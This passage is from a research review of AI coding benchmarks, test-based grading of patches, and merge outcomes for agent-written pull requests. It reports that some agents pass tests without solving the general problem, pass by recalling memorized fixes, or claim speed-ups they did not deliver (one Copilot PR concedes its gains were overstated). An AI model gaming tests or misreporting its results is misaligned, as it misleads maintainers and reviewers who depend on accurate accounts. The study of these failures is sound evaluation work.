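| Model | GSO: matches expert | SWE-fficiency score | Score with minimum of 0.5 | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 |
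| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.888 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.818 | 0.919 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.767 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 |

Six of the eight change rank. The adjusted scores look flattering because a model that changed nothing would still get at least 0.5, so 0.952 doesn't mean 95% of the expert's performance. The median ratio is easier to interpret. On the middle task, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 slightly beat the expert. (Claude Opus 4.6's 41.2% on GSO is also a little above PerfAgent's 39.2%, though PerfAgent's figure excludes suspected cheats.)

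The official rankings on the two benchmarks order 9 of the 28 pairs of models differently. GPT-5 comes second on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. When the researchers scored the SWE-fficiency patches by GSO's rule, six differences remained, so the scoring rule explains only part of the mismatch. The tasks also differ, and each SWE-fficiency score comes from a single attempt per task, so chance plays some role. A small difference in rank on either benchmark is weak evidence that one model optimizes code better than another.

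### The best of ten attempts

The audit also contains the most favourable result for models on these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues took the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that met their own rules in every replay and looked at ten public submissions for each. On 384 tasks (85%), at least one submission matched or beat the expert. On 449, at least one correct patch made the code faster.

Most of the remaining 66 tasks were near misses, with the best patch typically reaching 85% of the expert's speed-up on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. Of the 660 attempts at these tasks, 451 (68%) improved the code, 46 were correct but no faster, 160 failed the tests or another check, and 3 didn't finish. About half of the best patches used the same general kind of optimization as the expert's but applied it less thoroughly. So although a single attempt often misses the bottleneck, the best of ten usually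 finds a useful idea.

The 85% figure is not the chance that one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

If ten independent attempts each had a 17% chance of success on every task, at least one would succeed on nearly 85% of tasks. The actual success rates are higher. Claude Opus 4.6 beat the expert on 258 of SWE-fficiency's 498 tasks, or 52%. Even at 40%, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success on more than 99% of tasks, so the 66 tasks without a success suggest that most models fail on the same tasks.

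Someone also has to choose the best patch. The audit did this afterwards, using the benchmark's workloads and the expert's patch for comparison. A maintainer with ten patches has no expert patch to compare them with, and may not have a script that reproduces the slowness. With good tests and a good workload, a maintainer could time all ten and keep the fastest correct one, at roughly ten times the cost. The pooled result is more relevant in that case, because it shows what models can achieve when there is a reliable way to choose between their patches. Ma and colleagues score a single attempt because maintainers can't be expected to review several versions of every pull request. Zhang and colleagues publish the score of every run in the microservice benchmark, so readers can work out both the average and the best.

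Choosing the patch with the fastest timing also exaggerates its speed. If ten equally fast patches have timings that vary by 2% (one standard deviation), the chosen patch will look about 3% faster than it is. Timing it again and using only the new result removes this bias.

The problem is worse when any gain counts as success. *HPC-Bench* (2026) tests models on scientific programs and counts a success if one of three attempts is correct and fast enough. On ordinary single-processor code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 72% of the time when the new version only had to be at least as fast as the old one, but 17% of the time when it had to be 1.5 times as fast. A correct change with no effect will measure slightly faster about half the time, so a model that made three such changes would have about a seven in eight chance of success at the lower threshold. Meeting that threshold is therefore weak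 evidence that a model can optimize code.

### GPU kernels and realistic baselines

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two tables of numbers. Kernels do most of the computing when people train or use neural networks, so many researchers have asked language models to write faster ones. KernelBench, a standard benchmark from 2025, contains 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete networks. In each problem, the model receives working code in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and must write a faster replacement.

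The measured speed-up depends largely on the choice of baseline. By default, PyTorch multiplies matrices at full 32-bit precision. On recent Nvidia chips, a one-line setting lets it round the numbers slightly and use much faster circuits, with negligible loss of accuracy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, turned this setting on for the baseline, as a practitioner would. They also tested the kernels on larger, smaller and negative input values, because some fast kernels gave correct answers only for the kind of input in the standard tests.

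Seven models each had five attempts per problem, with no chance to run the code, and only the fastest correct kernel counted. Under the standard method, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times the baseline's speed. With the realistic baseline and the extra tests, that figure fell to 0.88, slower on average than the code its kernels were meant to replace.

The new baseline accounts for most of the fall in measured speed-up where matrix multiplication dominates. On chains of operations, changing the baseline cut GPT-5.5's speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the extra tests lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations, the extra tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline cut it to 0.90. Timings also don't measure memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch.

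Despite the average of 0.88, GPT-5.5's kernels beat the realistic baseline on 53% of the problems, so a developer who timed each kernel and kept only the faster ones would still gain. One kernel carried out a seven-step formula in a single pass over the data and ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

The result also depends on numerical precision. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a speed-up of 1.63 on chains of operations. It had often combined several steps to avoid moving data in and out of memory, which saves a larger share of the time when the multiplication itself is faster. On one problem, the same strategy gave a speed-up of 0.21 at 32 bits and 1.70 at 16 bits. However, GPT-5.5 produced correct solutions for only 84.5% of the chains at 16 bits, compared with 99% at 32 bits.

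Even the stricter PyTorch baseline is fairly easy to beat, because it runs operations one at a time. PyTorch can also compile a program, which combines some steps automatically, and chip vendors supply hand-tuned libraries. *LARK* (2026) compares generated kernels with all three. On an Nvidia H100, the kernels averaged 5.5 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch, 2.6 times that of compiled PyTorch, and 1.46 times that of the fastest vendor library, where one existed. Baselines also improve over time. *FastKernels* (2026) found that the speed of its reference software drifted by 1–9% over four months for the typical model, enough to erase a small gain.

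Models did much better in a more recent study that let them test and revise their work. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told an agent, mostly running Anthropic's Fable 5.1, to write a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one. The agent had a graphics processor and built its own tests and timing code. The researchers then timed every kernel themselves, clearing the cache before each measurement. On eight of ten operations, the agent's kernels were 1.14 to 2.34 times as fast as the best human-maintained library. They were about as fast on another (0.99 times) and slower on the last (0.77 times), the forward step of FlashAttention-4, a heavily optimized routine for language models.

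This is strong evidence that models can now improve on expert kernels, but the comparison favours the agent because it wrote a separate kernel for each input size, whereas a library has to work well for many. The 0.88 in *KernelBench-Verified* comes from models that wrote each kernel without running it, so it doesn't establish a limit for agents that can run their kernels.

### From a kernel to a whole program

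A faster kernel helps only as much as the program depends on it. If operation *i* takes a share *s*ᵢ of the running time and becomes σᵢ times as fast, the total time falls by

Σ *s*ᵢ (1 − 1/σᵢ).

This is a form of Amdahl's law. Making an operation 1.235 times as fast saves 0.6% of the total time if the operation takes up 3% of that time, and 7.6% if it takes up 40%.

Agarwal and colleagues gave 56 single-operation problems from KernelBench to GPT-5.6 and compared each kernel it wrote with the fastest of several PyTorch baselines, including compiled versions. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of the problems. For 22 problems (39%), the kernel was faster than the baseline when the researchers checked and timed it again, with a median speed-up of 1.235×. Three other claimed speed-ups disappeared on re-timing. The researchers also describe ten errors in their own measurements, two of which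 had hidden real gains. They found four of the ten by running a hand-written kernel of known quality through the whole process.

They then recorded where seven real workloads spend their time and added up the operations that a generated kernel might plausibly speed up. They left out matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, which already run on highly tuned libraries.

| Workload | Share of time within reach | Projected saving |
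|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, in use | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in use | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Language model, 14 billion parameters, in training | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| Image classifier, in use | 46.1% | not estimated |
| Image classifier, in training | 55.3% | not estimated |
| Recommendation system, in training | 41.9% | 6.2% |
| Recommendation system, in use | 58.2% | 8.6% |

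The projections multiply the share within reach by the fraction of kernels that beat the baseline and by the fraction of time that the median successful kernel saves. For the recommendation system, the researchers wrote 12 new problems, and GPT-5.6 beat the baseline on five, with a median speed-up of 1.552 among those five. That gives 58.2% × 41.7% × (1 − 1/1.552), or 8.6%. The projections for language models match the formula only with the same success rate and speed-up, which come from a different kind of program. With the KernelBench rates, the savings would be about 0.7% for the larger language model and 1.2–1.3% for the smaller one.

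These estimates also assume that generated kernels can't beat the tuned libraries, which *JustGoal* gives some reason to doubt. Its agent wrote code that ran 14% faster than the expert code for the backward step of FlashAttention-4, which is used in training. But four matrix-multiplication kernels take 82.8% of the time in the 70-billion-parameter model, and the *JustGoal* agent didn't try to speed up plain matrix multiplication.

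## Whether a change that passes its tests is correct

The speed benchmarks, like most other measures of how well models program, treat a patch as correct if it passes the tests. Researchers have checked this assumption mainly on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, because thousands of model-written patches for its tasks are public.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report, that a developer resolved with a pull request. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch that must pass two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the original code and passes with the developer's fix, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The second set passes both before and after the developer's fix, so it checks whether the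 patch breaks anything that already worked.

In one task from SymPy, an algebra library, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic evaluation was off crashed with a false error about imaginary coordinates. An agent, CodeStory, stopped the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off. Its patch passed every test, but with evaluation off, users could now create points with imaginary coordinates, which SymPy is supposed to refuse. The developer had repaired the check instead.

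In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 with clear descriptions and fair tests. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard version. The best score on it had reached 80.9% by February 2026. SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, has 731 public tasks that need larger changes.

Tests may pass a wrong patch, which makes a model look better than it is, or fail a correct one, which makes it look worse. In the formula from the first section, the first error raises *b*, the share of bad changes that get through, and the second lowers *a*, the share of good changes that get through.

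### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer edited in the original pull request, so it can miss damage elsewhere. When the researchers ran each project's full test suite, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) had broken something.

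They then built a tool, PatchDiff, to find differences in behaviour between each model's patch and the developer's. It works in five steps:

1. It discards patches that are identical to the developer's apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests and records which functions call which. From this it picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the edited code.
3. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
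4. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets two chances to repair it.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times on both versions and drops those with unsteady results.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches (29.6%). A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers read a sample of 77 of them. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify the correct behavior. In one undecided case, a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't be saved to a file because it held a reference to the window that displayed it. The agent's patch dropped the reference, which is common practice, while the developer's patch kept it available after reloading. The issue didn't specify whether the reference should be available then.

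Half of the 22 wrong patches solved the reported problem but caused a regression, as in the SymPy example. Six fixed the problem only for some inputs, three made unnecessary changes that did harm, and two contained plain programming errors. Of all 77 patches by the agent, 27% changed something that the developer's patch didn't, and only 5% left out something that the developer changed.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample and the full test suites that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If the 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%. PatchDiff will also have missed some differences, because it used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to write the tests.

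Most of these errors look like ordinary programming mistakes. But models also sometimes write code that works for the tested cases without solving the general problem, and a passing result doesn't distinguish this from an ordinary mistake.

### Correct patches that fail

The largest audits of the opposite error, in which tests reject correct changes, come from OpenAI, whose own models are scored on these benchmarks. OpenAI therefore has an interest in blaming failures on the tests, though it was also criticizing a benchmark it had helped create.

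OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

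In one task, the model must change Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that its diagrams show the types of variables. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function the developer created, but the issue doesn't mention that name. A patch that produces correct diagrams with a differently named function therefore fails before any tests run. Another task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in SymPy. The model receives only one of these issues, but the tests check all three.

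The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, and those are the most likely to have bad tests. The 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16% of the full 500, but OpenAI didn't check 362 of the 500 for flaws.

Models can also pass tests like these from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of Django, a framework for building websites. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce developers' fixes or details of tasks, in some cases word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

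OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later in 2026, after a similar audit of all 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and two groups then reviewed them separately. A researcher, assisted by agents that could run the code, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both figures could be too low, since nobody reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed.

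Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents working with their researcher judged it to be the main problem in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27–34% of tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 66–73%. So at least 8–14 percentage points of the top score must come from broken tasks, where the model passed weak tests, or guessed or had memorized an unstated requirement. Broken tests can raise a score as well as lower it, and the total score doesn't show which effect is larger.

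### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers may not want a patch even if it behaves correctly, for example because it is hard to read. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, published a review of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, covering 95 tasks. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

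The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches people had written. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%.

After adjustment for inconsistent reviews, the models' scores from maintainers' reviews were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that even with the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

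The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models. Many of the rejected patches therefore work, so the rejection of half the passing patches is compatible with the estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong.

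METR stresses that the agents couldn't revise their patches after feedback, as human contributors normally can. It expects better instructions to solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. A project that sends comments back to the agent may merge many more of the agent's patches than this experiment suggests.

The review differed from normal practice in other ways. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognized human patches that their project had merged. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one maintainer in the study, so we can't tell whether the project or the person was stricter. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. METR found only weak evidence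 that the share of mergeable patches was growing more slowly than test scores.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, for 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They would have accepted a failing patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit, which seems to contradict this, studied the tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's small set came from a pilot and a later check. Overly strict tests probably cause few of the failures among ordinary patches, but many of those on the remaining tasks that a strong model can't solve.

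Maintainers are also scarce, and reviewing takes time, so researchers have looked for checks that need less human work. Maintainers' decisions on live pull requests, where contributors can respond to comments, are a separate body of evidence.

### Extra tests, comparisons, proofs and model reviewers

| Check | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Extra generated tests | The patch gives the wrong result on a particular input, if the test is fair | Whether the patch is correct on untested inputs |
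| Differential testing | Two versions behave differently on a particular input | Which version is right, unless behaviour was supposed to stay the same |
| Formal proof | The code meets a written specification on every allowed input | Whether the specification describes what people wanted |
| Language model as reviewer | A likely defect, even one that no test covers | That a patch without reported defects is correct |

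None of them shows that a change makes a program faster, which still takes careful timing.

**Extra tests.** In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to strengthen the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They first looked for lines that affect the edited code or depend on it, and had a model write tests for any lines that the existing tests didn't run. Then they had a model write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and write more tests to catch them. In a separate step, they loosened tests that required details of the developer's own solution.

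Of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed stronger ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, Django gives a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting other values to text. They fail if the password is stored as a number.

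*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in another Django task. The task requires changes to a function that makes special characters safe to display on a web page and to the code that turns web addresses into links. The tests never run the link code, so a patch that fixes only the function passes. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests and found that 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks (15.7%) were wrong.

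Generated tests, like developers' tests, can be too strict. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang rechecked 90 Django patches by hand and with models. Of 60 that had failed the tests from *SWE-ABS*, they reclassified 8 as correct, mostly because the test required a detail such as a particular name or message. Of 30 that had passed, they reclassified 3 as wrong. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the issue required the behaviour that each failed test checked. For the other 52 failed patches, it answered yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14.

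That was a single model's opinion, and a project may need behaviour that an issue doesn't mention. Django's users, for example, would presumably want numeric passwords to keep working. Even so, the 19.8% is better read as the share of patches that differ from the developer's in a way that might matter, rather than the share that fail to do what the issue asked. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures both kinds of error in generated tests by scoring the tests against sets of correct and incorrect patches for the same issue.

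**Differential testing** runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results, as PatchDiff does. The second version can be an expert's patch or the old code. When a change is meant to alter behaviour, comparing it with the old code reveals little about whether it is correct. *DiffTestGen* (2026), a tool that uses a language model to write tests for the changed code, found differences in 78.2% of the pull requests it examined. Many of those differences must have been intended, so someone still has to separate them from the faults.

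The method is much stronger for changes that should preserve behaviour, such as optimizations and refactorings (rewrites that make code easier to maintain), because the old code's output is the right answer for any input. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) applies this to 3,538 refactorings by six models, using many automatically generated inputs. Between 19% and 35% of the refactorings changed the program's behaviour, depending on the model, with GPT-4o and two others at 19–22%. These are old models by now, but they often failed at what seems an easy task.

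For bug fixes, the developer's patch is a better comparison than the old code. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for inputs on which patches by Claude Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the developer's. Opus 4.8 had solved 85.0% of SWE-bench Verified according to the hidden tests, but only 58.2% of its patches both passed those tests and showed no difference in the search, so nearly a third of the passing patches differed somewhere. The search was more thorough than PatchDiff's, but the researchers counted every difference as a flaw, whereas Wang and colleagues could confirm an error in only 22 of the 77 differing patches they read.

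The share of wrong patches that pass, which is *b* in the formula, is also larger than the share of passing patches that are wrong. The top agent in *SWE-ABS* solved 394 of 500 tasks by the original tests and 311 by the stronger ones. If the 189 attempts that failed the stronger tests were all wrong, 83 of them, or 44%, passed the original tests. The same calculation gives 64% for Claude Opus 4.8, and about 13% for the three agents in the 2025 study if 11% of their passing patches were wrong. The first two figures are probably too high, because they count every difference or failed test as an error. But even 13% is well above the 5% in the first section's main example.

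**Proofs.** A formal proof covers every allowed input, which no set of tests can do. Someone first has to write a specification in a language that a computer can check. For a task in which Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram, the specification in *SWE-Proof* requires the plot's limits to fit tightly around all its points. The new code is then rewritten in the same kind of language, together with assumptions about the existing functions it calls. Finally, a program checks the proof that the code meets the specification.

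Ma, Mikek and colleagues did this for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using the developers' fixes. They then tested how much a specification helps Claude Opus 4.8:

| What the model had | Tasks solved, by the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| The same, plus a tool for checking proofs against its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the necessary edits | 88.2% |
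| A correct formal specification and the tool | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification helps a lot, but the model gained nothing from writing its own. When it had to write specifications from the issue and the code, only 56% passed an audit by other language models. The most common flaw was describing only some of the functions involved. A patch can satisfy such a specification without solving the issue.

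The proof also depends on two unproved claims. The assumptions about existing functions must be true, and the Python patch must do the same thing as the version in the proof language. The researchers checked both with large numbers of test inputs and with language models that looked for counterexamples. These are good checks, but they leave some of the uncertainty that a proof is meant to remove.

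A more direct approach is to prove that two pieces of code are equivalent. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a system that translates a model's argument for equivalence into formal logic and checks it. The researchers tried it on 20 examples, and it represented the code adequately in 15. Twenty examples are far too few to estimate an error rate for large programs. The approach would suit optimizations best, because the old code can serve as the specification.

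A language model can also review a patch by reading it, running the code and deciding whether to accept it. Shen and colleagues tested three Anthropic models as reviewers on the 90 Django patches mentioned above, of which 55 were wrong and 35 correct after the corrections. All 90 had passed the original tests. Each model reviewed each patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software has a model review every change before it goes in.

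| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong patches. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect that made the patch wrong. It may have treated the defect as outside the issue's scope, which would often have been reasonable. At high effort, Opus accepted 17 of the 32 patches that failed a test for behavior the issue apparently didn't require, but only 1 of the 6 that failed a test for behavior the issue clearly required. Six patches are too few to show that Opus reliably catches clear-cut errors.

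Opus had also memorized many of these fixes in training. Given only the text of the issue, it could reproduce 67% of the developers' changed lines that weren't already in that text. It accepted wrong patches more often on issues whose fix it had memorized completely (57% at high effort, compared with 31% for partly memorized fixes). Those patches may have been harder to judge, and the result is weak evidence about private code that the model has never seen.

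Other studies find different balances between the two errors. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a model reviewer accepted 93% of the patches that human raters had agreed were valid, but only 65% of the patches it accepted were valid. The raters had at first disagreed about 14 of the 22 patches it wrongly accepted. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that five models often judged correct code to be faulty, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse.

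Developers can choose how strictly a model reviewer screens patches. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), engineers tuned one to keep poor patches away from their colleagues. On their benchmark, it correctly rejected 72 unacceptable patches and wrongly rejected 11 acceptable ones. The engineers accepted the wrong rejections because poor patches waste human reviewers' time.

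How useful such a reviewer is depends on how many of the changes it reviews are correct. Opus at high effort accepts 94% of correct patches and 45% of wrong ones, so its acceptance roughly doubles the odds that a patch is correct. About five in six of the Django patches that pass the original tests (83%) also pass the stronger ones. If 83% of the patches are correct, then 91% of those Opus accepts would be correct. If only 3% of proposed changes were good and Opus performed equally well on them, only 6% of the changes it accepted would be good.

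## Model-written pull requests in open-source projects

On live projects, unlike in METR's review, agents can respond to comments, and maintainers have to keep working with the code they merge. Since 2025, agents have opened enough pull requests on GitHub, the main website for open-source projects, for researchers to measure how often people merge them. One group has also run some of the changes to test whether they work.

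### What AIDev records

Most of these studies use the same collection of PRs, which *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes. The collection contains 932,791 PRs that five agents had opened by August 2025 in 116,211 repositories (a repository holds one project's code and history). It also includes comments, reviews, edits and a timeline of events for the 33,596 PRs in repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users).

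Li, Zhang and Hassan found the PRs in AIDev through traces that the agents leave, such as Devin's account name or the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). AIDev therefore omits model-written code that a person submitted without such a trace, as well as attempts that someone discarded before opening a PR. Because those discarded attempts are missing, it can't be used to calculate a success rate for everything the agents wrote.

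The PRs are also unevenly spread across agents and types of task. OpenAI's Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 PRs, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 14,450 that add features, 8,106 that fix bugs and 3,887 that change documentation.

A merge shows that someone with permission accepted the change, but who that is depends on the agent. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open PRs from the account of the person who runs them (the operator), who can often merge them too. Copilot and Devin open PRs from their own bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them. The table gives merge rates for all kinds of PR from *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) and for performance fixes from Qi and colleagues. Both sets of rates exclude PRs that are still open.

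| Author | Account that opens the PR | All PRs: merged | Performance fixes: merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Operator | 85.8% | 73% |
| Cursor | Operator | 74.6% | 42% |
| Claude Code | Operator | 71.3% | 73% |
| Devin | Bot | 55.5% | 30% |
| Copilot | Bot | 55.0% | 50% |
| People | Their own | 82.6% | not counted |

Codex's pull requests are merged at a higher rate than people's, but that doesn't show that it writes better code. The human pull requests come from more popular projects, and most of Codex's merged work was accepted by the person who ran it rather than by an independent reviewer. Among merged performance fixes, operators merged their own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor.

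Operators merged 306 performance fixes themselves, 209 of them within an hour and nearly all of those without a written comment from anyone. For example, the owner of wavesurfer.js, which draws sound waves on web pages, merged a 19-line Codex fix after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store frequency data so that zooming wouldn't recompute it. But the new code never stores the data it computes from the decoded audio, so the program still recomputes the frequencies every time.

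Even a review comment doesn't prove that a person read the code. In crewAI, a project for building agents, 220 of 283 agent-written pull requests have a comment from a maintainer's account that opens with a statement that AI agents did the review. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

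### Selecting 1,262 performance fixes

Performance fixes are useful for testing whether merged PRs deliver the improvements they claim, because anyone with the old and new code can run both and compare. Qi and colleagues started with 71,677 PRs from a later version of AIDev, which runs to October 2025 and adds a sixth agent, Google's Jules. They looked for PRs meant mainly to remove an inefficiency in the product itself, such as wasted time, memory or database queries.

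A text filter scored each title and description for phrases such as "takes too long" and kept 7,660 PRs. Two language models then classified each PR independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and kept 1,613. Finally, two of the researchers checked each of these and a third settled their disagreements, which left 1,262 fixes from 582 repositories. Most of the PRs the researchers removed were features or refactorings that only mentioned performance. They estimate that the text filter missed about a tenth of the performance fixes.

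By the cutoff, people had merged 625 of the fixes, closed 480 without merging them, and left 157 open. Excluding the open fixes, the merge rate was 57%. The typical merge took 1.2 hours and the typical rejection about a day.

Speed measurements seem to have played little part in these decisions. In 61% of the rejections nobody gave a reason, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3%. One of those requests concerned a graphics add-on for the game Skyrim, where Copilot had added 123 lines of code to store some frequently used data. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice. Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first described, and the pull request was closed four hours after it opened.

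### Running rejected and merged fixes

Qi and colleagues then ran two small samples of the fixes, one rejected and one merged, under different rules.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Random, from fixes that report a measurement | By judgement, from fixes that change a test and are practical to run |
| Measurement | 3 runs per version on one workload | 12 runs per version at each of three workload sizes |
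| Standard for success | At least half of the claimed gain | At least 5% faster, statistically significant, and consistent with any number claimed |
| Fixes that ran | 23 | 30 |
| Met the standard | 6 | 18 |
| Faster, but too far below the claim | 4 | 3 |
| Did not deliver | 13 | 9 |

For the rejected sample, they drew 30 fixes, of which seven couldn't run because they needed a live database or a very large build. An agent using Claude Opus built the old and new versions of the others and timed both. If *c* is the claimed speed-up and *m* the measured one, the claim held when

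*m* − 1 ≥ (*c* − 1) / 2.

A claimed speed-up of 2, for instance, needed a measured speed-up of at least 1.5. Where the PR gave no number, 1.2 was enough.

Six of the 23 claims held. Of the 13 pull requests whose claims failed outright, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change it described. One fix to a database query engine made a query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. The changed code in Cal.com, the scheduling application from the first section, ran 25% slower and returned only half of the time slots for one time zone.

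Some rejected fixes were improvements. One cut a project-planning chart's redraws by a factor of 37, and another cut memory allocations by a factor of eight. But two of the ten fixes that were at least partly faster broke something else. One gave a 19% speedup to a tool that finds the buttons and links on a web page, but the tool then found only 1,334 of the 2,000 on a test page.

The researchers tested the merged sample more carefully, alternating between the old and new versions and judging each fix at the largest of the three workload sizes. Eighteen of the 30 fixes made the program faster and met any specific number claimed for them, three made it faster but fell short of the claimed number, and nine showed no significant gain or made it slower. The median speed-up was 1.8. Only ten of the fixes came with a specific number, and four of those reached it.

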